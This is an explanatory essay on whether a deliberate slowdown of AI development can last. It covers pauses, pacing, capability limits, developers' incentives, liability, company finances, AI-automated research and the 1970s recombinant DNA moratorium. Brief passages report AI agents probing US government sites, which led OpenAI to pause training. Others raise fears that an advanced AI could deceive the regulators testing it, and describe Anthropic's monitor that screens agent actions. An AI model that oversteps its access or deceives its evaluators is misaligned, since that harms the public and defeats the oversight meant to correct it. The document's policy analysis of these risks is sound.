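# Whether a deliberate slowdown of AI can last, and how that depends on the incentive to improve AI

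## What it means to slow AI on purpose, and to keep it slow

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly because companies and governments have wanted it to and have paid for the necessary chips, electricity and researchers. Since 2023, a growing number of people, including the heads of companies that build the strongest systems, have proposed slowing it on purpose. Can people keep choosing for years not to build more capable AI, when they are able to and many of them want to?

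Restraint here means deliberately keeping AI capabilities below what a developer or a society could build. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time, together with the developers who build them. How hard restraint is depends on willingness to improve, meaning how much an actor, such as a company or a government, expects to gain from the next step in capability after subtracting the costs and risks it would bear itself. This measure leaves out harm to others. A company that expects large profits from a better model, and expects others to bear most of any damage, therefore has a high willingness to improve even if the step does the world more harm than good.

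The idea of slowing down AI became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The idea returned in July 2026, when employees of the frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Stan (2026) gave the early count of signatories in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number later rose to 1,386. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* On November 30 Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI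 becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and Amodei outlined a law that would include speed limits. By December 1 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios and policy proposals, had replied that developers should pause as soon as possible.

### How AI capability grows

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. In training, a computer program adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text, images or code well. This takes computing power, or compute, which developers measure in arithmetic operations. With more compute, a developer can train a larger model on more data, and such models have generally been more capable. The supply of compute grows because developers buy more chips and because chip makers sell faster ones for the same price.

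Researchers also find methods that reach the same ability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Gains from these methods multiply with gains from added compute. If a developer triples its compute and its researchers halve the amount needed for a given result, it can achieve what would have taken six times its original compute with the old methods.

After this first round of training, developers train the model further with rewards. The model attempts tasks that a person or program can score, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software that must pass tests, and the training program then makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Much of a model's ability to carry out long tasks comes from this stage.

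AI systems now do part of the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Each better model speeds up work on the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of this process.

### Forms of restraint

A pause stops capability growth for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Pauses differ mainly in their exit condition, the event or finding that ends a slowdown. The exit condition in the 2023 letter was a date. When OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Participants in a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, summarised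 in the Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought*, suggested other exit conditions. A "regulatory pause" would last until governments had set up an agency able to vet new models. A "surgical pause" would start just before dangerous AI arrives and stop just before a less careful rival catches up.

Pacing lets capabilities grow, but no faster than safety work can keep up. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models, take adequate time to make them safe, and let outside evaluators confirm it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing more broadly, as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction, which would include a pause.

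A developer can slow down to a schedule, or it can wait at each step until somebody has shown that the step is safe. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable, and roughly estimates that a 15 per cent cap would delay a runaway acceleration of AI by a year. This works like a schedule, because capabilities keep rising whether or not safety work has caught up. Under a safety condition, growth stops if the evidence doesn't come, and pacing becomes a pause of unknown length. Amodei has also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Each wait is a short pause, but the rule as a whole is pacing. If new models would otherwise come six months apart,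 and the wait adds its full length, they would come eight or nine months apart.

A capability limit is a level of ability, or of a measured proxy for it, that developers agree not to exceed. Participants in the 2023 debate often used training compute as the proxy, and would have banned any model trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. A limit can change over time, and OpenAI's leaders want safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

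An indefinite ban has no end date, but it need not be permanent. David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) argued for an international moratorium on dangerous kinds of model, overseen by a body that could relax the rules one area at a time as safety experts came to agree that certain systems were safe enough. Existing models would stay in use, and academics could keep studying them. Others wanted a total stop because they feared that an advanced AI could deceive the regulators testing it, or do harm while being tested. In practice, an indefinite ban on AI more capable than today's best models is a capability limit set at today's level, with no decision about when to raise it.

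Developers can also practice selective restraint, holding back one dangerous skill while the others improve. A company could remove material on breaking into computers from a model's training data, for example, but let the model get better at medicine and mathematics. However, skills overlap, and a model that can find software flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, discusses a broader plan of this sort, in which developers build narrower tools instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. He suspects that the trade-offs will be more severe than the plan's supporters hope.

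An example with invented numbers shows how much the effects of these rules differ over time. Suppose a measure of capability is 1 today and would double every six months if nobody slowed it down.

| Rule | Level after 3 years | Level after 6 years | Shortfall after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 64 | 4,096 | none |
| One-year pause, then the old speed | 16 | 1,024 | 4-fold |
| Pacing at half speed | 8 | 64 | 64-fold |
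| Limit at ten times today's level | 10 | 10 | about 410-fold |
| Indefinite ban on passing today's level | 1 | 1 | 4,096-fold |

After the pause ends, AI stays a year behind where it would have been, but nobody has to keep holding back. Under pacing, a limit or a ban, the shortfall keeps growing, and so does the jump that anyone could make by breaking the rule. The calculations somewhat overstate the shortfalls in the lower rows because they assume that the methods and chips available to developers keep improving at full speed. A long ban would probably reduce funding for both. The shortfall after the pause would also be smaller than the table shows if developers then progressed unusually fast by using potential that had built up while they waited (an overhang). Selective restraint has no row because it needs at least two measures, one restrained and one not.

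### The 2023 letter, and slowdowns that nobody chose

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said its 2023 letter asked only for six months without training any model larger than GPT-4. Other AI research could continue, and so could the use of systems already on the market. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that more than 30,000 people signed, including well-known AI researchers and industry executives. No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies, and that their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

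Even people who wanted AI slowed found a six-month pause hard to defend. According to Astral Codex Ten, the debate's organisers could not find one participant to argue for a plain six-month pause, although many of them had signed the letter. Amodei argued in 2026 that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, so the extra time would have been of little use. Another objection was that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so they could have observed the full pause without giving anything up.

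If that was right, the pause would not have been restraint, because a developer shows restraint only by building less than it otherwise could have. Outsiders rarely know what it could have built. For the same reason, Manheim worried that a voluntary six-month pause could be a pretense, with companies working as before and releasing the results slightly later.

Developers also slow down when they run out of funding, chips or ideas. Such a slowdown ends when the shortage does, without anyone deciding to end it, and a slowdown caused by a lack of chips is not evidence that people can hold back when chips are plentiful. Chip export controls are a mixed case, because the government withholding the chips slows its rival deliberately, but the rival's developers have not chosen to slow down and may be as willing as ever to improve AI.

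### Slowing down alone or together

Unilateral restraint is slowing down without any promise that rivals will do the same. Carlsmith distinguishes two versions. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", spending its head start on safety work but resuming before others overtake it. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Burning a lead sacrifices less, but it can last only as long as the lead does. Astral Codex Ten half-jokingly put the right length of pause at 1.9999 years if the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years away. Nobody knows the size of a lead that exactly, so a careful developer would have to end its pause sooner. Dropping out can last as long as the developer likes, but the developers still in the race keep creating the risk it wanted to avoid.

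Collective restraint is several actors slowing down together, by agreement or under a common rule. It avoids the limits of slowing down alone, but any party could defect by speeding up while the others keep to the slowdown. The parties therefore want verification, or ways to check on one another. Amodei's first step towards pacing is verification by outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. Manheim thought in 2023 that a halt announced by a single company or country would not be credible without assurances, and would favour the least responsible developers.

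The same slowdown can be collective at one level and unilateral at another. If the United States passed a law that held back every American developer, no American company would lose ground to another, but the country would be slowing down alone. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about rules within a country, where a government already exists to make and enforce them. No such body exists between countries, and he isn't sure people should want one.

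### What would count as lasting

How long a slowdown has to last depends on its purpose. Proposals range from Amodei's 60 to 90 days between models to the "many years" that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks necessary to make the risk very small. Goodwill or slack in the schedule can sustain a slowdown for a few months, but one that lasts years has to pass four tests.

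A deliberate slowdown has to survive rivals who do not slow. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by employees, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A slowdown can survive this pressure if those who keep to it continue after a competitor speeds up, or if the arrangement gives competitors sufficient reason not to speed up. Lifland argues for an international deal because he thinks the American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown required.

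A slowdown also has to last even as it gets cheaper to break. Training a frontier model now takes so many specialised chips that a government can hope to notice and prevent it. But as chips get cheaper and training methods need fewer of them, more and more people can train the same model. Astral Codex Ten followed this trend to a world in which anybody can train a dangerous model on a laptop and governments must either restrict ordinary computers or give up. Its author still thought a total stop might gain a few decades. Carlsmith doubts that a complete halt can last that long, partly because many actors can build dangerous systems and partly because limits on research into methods are hard to verify.

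Public support also has to last through changes of government and any delayed medicines, lost income or inconvenience the slowdown causes. Support for a slowdown in a survey is weak evidence that it will last. Astral Codex Ten predicted that many people would accept a ban on advanced AI because they dislike AI, but would turn against the ban once it interfered with their laptops.

The remaining test is whether people can end the slowdown on purpose. A slowdown that nobody can decide to lift will end only when it breaks down, possibly all at once. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, feared that a pause meant to be temporary might drag on because there was no agreed way to end it, and then either collapse suddenly or need ever harsher international pressure to keep it up. A fixed end date is simple to set, but it may arrive before anyone has learned how to make the next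 models safe. Requiring proof of safety could prolong the slowdown indefinitely, since the proof may never come. Carlsmith prefers a standard for each new level of capability, with somebody in charge of approving the step once developers meet it. He also thinks governments are less likely to adopt a slowdown that lacks a serious plan for such approvals.

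## Who wants better AI, and how strongly

People push against a slowdown because they expect something from the next model. A simple formula gives an actor's willingness to improve, W, for a single step in capability:

W = G − C − (s × p × D)

Here G is the actor's gain from the step, such as added profit, and C is what the actor pays for it. D is the damage if the step goes badly, p is the chance that it does, and s is the share of the damage that falls on the actor. If W is above zero, the actor wants to go ahead.

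Suppose a stronger model would bring its developer $10 billion in profit, before the $3 billion it costs to build, and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion. A developer that would bear 5 per cent of the damage counts only $2.5 billion of that, so its expected gain from going ahead is $4.5 billion. The expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is $43 billion, leaving out what users gain.

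| Share of damage the developer bears | Expected damage it counts | Willingness to take the step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 14% | $7 billion | zero |
| 20% | $10 billion | −$3 billion |
| 100% | $50 billion | −$43 billion |

The model and its dangers are the same in every row. A developer that had to pay for 20 per cent of the harm would lose $3 billion by taking the step, and so would no longer want to take it. A law that makes companies pay for more of the harm they cause can therefore hold a developer back without forbidding anything.

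Liability has limits, though, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), about 19 per cent of $5 trillion. If its owners expected a disaster to wipe out that value, a 1 per cent chance of one would give them an expected loss of $9.65 billion, and they would turn the step down. The owners of a company worth $100 billion would expect to lose at most $1 billion and would go ahead. Liability also depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer that puts the chance at 0.1 per cent would take the step even if it were liable for 20 per cent of the loss. After the worst outcomes, no court could collect. Anthropic itself has warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports.

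The number of actors also affects the incentive to take risks. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses game theory to describe a case where the gain from a risky act and its total harm stay fixed, and each of N actors bears about 1/N of the harm. The more actors there are, the less harm each bears from its own act. In the example, each of seven equal actors would bear $7.1 billion of the harm and decline to act, but with eight actors, each share drops to $6.25 billion and each of them would act.

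Users often get more from a product than they pay for it. If a billion people each got $20 of value above the price, they would all want the model, even though the net loss would still be $23 billion. The expected damage is about $6 per person across eight billion people, and most of it falls on people who don't use the model. If users gained more than $43 billion in total, the step would be worth taking, but a developer with a 20 per cent share would still refuse it because it would be liable for harm to others without being paid for the benefits it gives away. A rule strict enough to stop harmful steps will therefore stop some good ones, unless developers can charge for more of what users gain.

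### Revenue and promised spending

Anthropic published detailed accounts in autumn 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that it took in $17 billion that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Developers spend much of the new revenue on compute, which helps them build the next model.

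AI companies have also committed to spending money they haven't yet earned. Anthropic's November filing listed about $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

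Such commitments raise willingness to improve by shrinking C. If Anthropic must pay for a data centre whether or not it trains a stronger model there, the building is no longer an added cost of training one. C still includes the researchers' time and the income that the same chips could have earned by serving customers. That income may be large. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on compute bought under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than long-term supply, and a company pays such prices when it needs more chips than it has. The commitments therefore require Anthropic to sell much more AI, which could be today's AI or something better.

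These payments also matter more in a long slowdown than in a short one. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so a 90-day wait between models would hardly strain it. Several years without revenue growth would be much harder, because the payments would keep coming due.

### Investors and share offerings

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that investors had put more than $90 billion into Anthropic in 2026 by the start of June. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. Prices like these are hard to justify unless profits grow far beyond their present level. Investors also bear less of the damage than the company does, because they can lose only what they invested.

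Anthropic's outside shareholders will have little formal power to demand speed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before first selling shares to the public, describes a trust whose members have no financial stake and will choose most of the board. The co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. In the formula, this duty lets directors count more of the damage than a court would make them pay for, but it doesn't specify how much more. Shareholders who disliked a slowdown could still sell their shares, making it more expensive for the company to raise money and reducing the value of its employees' shares.

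After reading the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the duty would bring much restraint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also writes that its core plan is to build AI that improves itself, and that it expects to lose to rivals without such AI.

Pressure from public shareholders might even lead AI companies to cut spending on new models. The consultancy Forrester, in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, predicted before any listing that going public would force Anthropic to choose between innovation, perhaps at a loss, and results for investors. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that OpenAI had put off its own offering. Altman said in September that the company would not go public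 in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI had raised its $122 billion only six months earlier, so it could delay more easily than a company short of money.

### Governments, patients and researchers

A government gains more kinds of benefit from better AI than a company does, such as military strength and growth across the whole economy, but it also bears more of the harm. If a quarter of the damage in the example fell on one country, its government would count $12.5 billion in harm. With the same $7 billion net gain as the developer, it would be $5.5 billion worse off and should want to stop. It would want to continue if it also valued staying ahead of a rival's army at $6 billion.

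Arguments about national security come up whenever people propose slowing down. Anthropic's Amodei warned in September that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, raised the same danger while questioning the companies' motives. Neither was speaking for a government, and a developer has its own reasons to describe its work as vital to the nation. Dasdan offers evidence from what governments have done, noting that Russia and Ukraine both rapidly expanded their production and use of drones during international talks on governing such weapons. But a country under attack has unusually strong reasons to arm, so this is weaker evidence of what governments want in peacetime.

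Patients with incurable illnesses may want better AI more than anyone. They could gain years of life, and they bear no more of the risk than other people. But they don't decide what developers build, and they have influence mainly through what they or their insurers would pay and through politicians moved by the moral case against delay. Scientists have more direct experience of what the best models can do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent AI results, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, faster ways to multiply matrices, and a search for new uses of existing drugs. Some of these took a great deal of compute, so many scientists would gain from cheaper AI as well as more capable AI.

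No filing quantifies researchers' curiosity or their wish for status among colleagues, and most of the evidence is anecdotal. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, one employee calls the past year of handing work to AI "a crazy adventure". Another describes days when everything works and it seems that "nothing I do matters". If AI takes over the interesting part of research, curiosity may become a weaker reason to hurry. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also show that people can enjoy this work and still want a way to slow it.

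### What AI-led research does to the cost

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* aims to track how much of the company's research AI now does. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company's model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026. In February it was under 1 per cent. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while a person supervises.

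Anthropic got the number by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much AI contributed, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). None of the measured work received the highest rating, which is for AI working with no human involvement. Because Anthropic's own model did the rating, the rise since February is better evidence than the exact percentage.

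In April 2026, Anthropic gave two human researchers and a group of Claude agents the same open problem, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the performance gap between a strong model trained with weak supervision and one trained on correct answers. The researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

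The main outside check comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They estimated that scores on an index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

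Outsiders cannot check all of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

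Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must speed up each researcher's work about ten times to double overall progress. Capability comes from compute as well as better methods, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study, and calls the estimate very uncertain.

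If the $3 billion step in the example consists of $1 billion for researchers' time and $2 billion for compute, making each researcher ten times as productive cuts the cost to $2.1 billion and raises the developer's willingness by $0.9 billion. The profit also arrives sooner. The need for compute and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas limit the saving. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the past rate of software improvement with the growth in the number of researchers behind it. They concluded that improvement had probably outpaced effort. If so, AI systems doing the research could keep speeding up progress even on a fixed stock of chips. Their data came from research done by people. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR has since looked at a company where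 AI does much of the work and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

Developers have not spent less as the steps toward better AI have become cheaper. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in a single quarter, though part of that went to serving customers. Dasdan describes a similar pattern in ordinary work. American output per hour grew about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, but people took little of the gain as free time, and annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000.

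### How a slowdown changes willingness

Willingness to maintain a slowdown changes after the slowdown begins. Nobody has yet observed developers keeping to a shared limit for years, so there is only indirect evidence on whether that willingness would grow or shrink.

Scarcity would strengthen the incentive to improve AI. In the example, the developer that bears 20 per cent of the damage loses $3 billion by taking the step. After two years in which nobody sells a stronger model, customers might pay enough to raise the gain from $10 billion to $15 billion, and better methods might cut the cost to $2 billion. The developer would then gain $3 billion by going ahead. Anthropic's accounts give some indication of how much being alone in the market could be worth. Contractual discounts and the price cuts that came with new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third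 quarters, probably partly because competitors were cutting their own prices. The first developer to break a slowdown would face little such competition until others caught up. Chinese developers' efforts to replace American chips under export controls also suggest that shortage can strengthen the wish to advance, although a rival imposed that shortage on them.

The gain from breaking a slowdown grows with the gap between what developers have built and what they could build. But a larger jump is probably more dangerous. If the developer in the last example thought the chance of disaster had doubled to 2 per cent, it would count $20 billion of expected damage and lose $7 billion on average by going ahead. The gap also widens more slowly if research stops along with training. Anthropic expects its figures for AI-led research to change if developers coordinate on pacing. That would matter because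 cheaper research is one reason to break a slowdown.

Progress on safety also makes developers more willing to go ahead, and many people who want a slowdown want it so that safety work can progress. But a developer may become willing too early. Suppose safety work cuts the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The developer with a 20 per cent share now gains $5 billion by going ahead, while everybody together, again leaving out users, still loses $3 billion. An exit condition that relies on the developer's own judgement, as in OpenAI's September pause, will tend to end the slowdown at that point.

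A taboo would lower willingness by adding to C, since a developer that broke it would lose employees, customers and perhaps permits. When the heads of the four biggest AI companies backed a slower pace in September, Berkowitz suggested that this might be their only way to avoid a crackdown with rules set by others. Data centres were unpopular, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Fear of a new law can fade after an election, but a taboo would stop people from doing the work even when it was legal and well paid. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors in October as central to its business. This suggests that the industry doesn't regard the work as shameful, since companies don't usually advertise things that their industry does.

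If investors expected a long slowdown, they would also move their capital elsewhere, chip makers would build fewer factories, and the next advance in AI would cost more. So far investors have stayed. Anthropic filed for its share sale and disclosed its spending commitments after the September endorsements. Long contracts would delay the effect. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 and to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. A slowdown shorter than these contracts could end before much of the capital had left.

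There is better evidence that people could gain a great deal more from the models they already have. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and methods cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year, even if frontier models stop improving. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years. Anthropic also expects major changes even if capabilities stay at today's level. In its first weeks, a project using the model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws, faster than people could repair them. Many customers don't buy the strongest model even when they can. Willison (2026) cited billing data from 70,000 companies, in which Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 per cent of July spending on Anthropic's models and the costlier Fable 5 for 8 per cent.

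All of this makes a slowdown easier for users to tolerate. It is less clear that it makes developers less willing to take the next step, because W measures what the step would add to their existing profits. A developer might earn more by using its staff and chips to bring existing models into hospitals and factories than by using them to train a new one. But the price of a given level of ability has been falling, partly through competition, by five- to thirteenfold a year according to estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite. Under a shared limit, slower developers would catch up with the leaders, and all of them would sell much the same product. A better model would again give the leaders something that only they could sell.

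The effects also work at different speeds. Customers can draw on unused gains from existing models from the first day of a slowdown, while the reward for a developer that breaks the slowdown starts small and grows. The desire for better AI could therefore fall for the first year or two, at least among customers, and then rise among developers, unless research funding has fallen in the meantime.

### When customers pay for safer AI

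Part of the demand for better AI is for AI that makes fewer mistakes. A more capable model can do things that no earlier model could, while a more reliable one does the same things with fewer failures. A safer one is less likely to harm people, including people who never chose to use it. Customers often get better reliability by buying the next model. Anthropic found that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026, while the company released several new models. A slowdown that blocked new models altogether would frustrate these customers, so developers would need to be free to fix faults in existing models.

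Customers will pay for safer AI when the harm would fall on them and they can tell which product is safer. If a software agent deletes a company's files, the company will look for a better agent. Customers also worry about their own data. Mowshowitz lists problems with Fable's data retention as one reason Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter.

Customers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. In the example, halving the chance of disaster would be worth $25 billion to the world. That is about $3 a person if shared equally, and each customer could hope that others would pay. It would be worth $1.25 billion to a developer that bears 5 per cent of the damage, so a developer considering only its own interest would spend no more than that.

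Developers spend on safety that protects themselves. Anthropic runs a monitor that checks its agents' actions before they happen. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Other software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review around 50 of the most serious. These agents work on Anthropic's own systems, so the company would be among the first to suffer from an accident. A developer's concern for safety in general is harder to measure. Anthropic publishes the share of its compute that goes to safety research, but cautions that such research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model.

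A rule can make safety worth more to a developer than customers will pay for it. Suppose the law allowed a developer to release the stronger model only after halving the risk. The developer with a 5 per cent share could then gain $5.75 billion from the stronger model, but only if it met that condition. It would have reason to spend up to $5.75 billion on the safety work, compared with $1.25 billion without the rule.

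## Whether a valuable technology is ever left unbuilt

Many people think a slowdown is futile because someone will build any technology that is valuable enough. If they are right, restraint can affect who builds the next AI system, and perhaps when, but not whether anyone does. The argument goes like this:

1. The technology is feasible.
2. It is very valuable to whoever has it.
3. Many actors could build it.
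4. Nobody can stop all of them.
5. Therefore someone will build it.

This conclusion is convenient for AI developers. *AI's False Gods* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that constant promises of human-level AI make its arrival look inevitable, as if another company would build it if the first one failed. The same promises help the companies attract investment. But a claim that raises money can still be true, so the premises need checking against cases where people tried to hold a technology back.

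The argument also leaves open when someone will build the technology, which could be next year or in three centuries. A ten-year slowdown succeeds even if someone builds it in the eleventh year.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a more careful version, which he called the technological completion conjecture. He conjectured that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

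The condition is about science and technology in general, so it would still hold under a worldwide ban on advanced AI as long as other research went on. Bostrom expects that people would then reach the neglected capability indirectly, or that better instruments and understanding would eventually make the direct route so easy that it took very little effort.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues. A permanent ban on some kind of AI would be an example of the second, if it held. He also notes that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it.

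So someone can accept the whole conjecture and still favour a slowdown. Ten years later, Bostrom himself argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that even if people were bound to develop every possible technology, when and in what order they arrived would still matter, and that protective technologies should ideally come before the destructive ones they protect against.

The same paper describes a hypothetical case in which restraint would almost certainly fail. Suppose that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The US government might have banned nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. The physicists who lost their jobs would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed right and told their colleagues. Spies and careless employees would have leaked the secret,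 and scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. The imaginary bomb is much easier to make than the real one, but no more valuable to a government.

### What the number of actors does to the odds

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on how many actors there are. Suppose n actors could build something, and each has a chance q of doing so in any given year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that nobody has built it after T years is (1 − q) raised to the power n × T. Over ten years, with invented values of q, this gives:

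| Yearly chance for each actor | Chance that none of 5 actors builds it | Chance that none of 50 actors builds it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 37% |

With fifty actors and a 2 per cent yearly chance each, someone is practically certain to build the technology, although any one of them would probably have abstained. This makes the inevitability argument persuasive. But the table also shows that cutting each actor's yearly chance to a tenth makes up for having ten times as many actors, so the number of actors alone doesn't make the technology inevitable.

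The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, but they rarely do. A law, a taboo or a shared source of funding can lower q for all of them at once, and a rival's breakthrough can likewise raise it.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to copy the genes of a monkey tumour virus inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria could spread cancer among people and pressed Berg to end the project, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Mertz dropped the project, but by 1973 other scientists were splicing genes for antibiotic resistance into the same bacterium.

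In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 26, 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The moratorium was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would have to be postponed or possibly abandoned.

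Many scientists protested the pause in recombinant DNA work, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed, though not unanimously, to let most of the work resume under safeguards that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* kept a few experiments on hold. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

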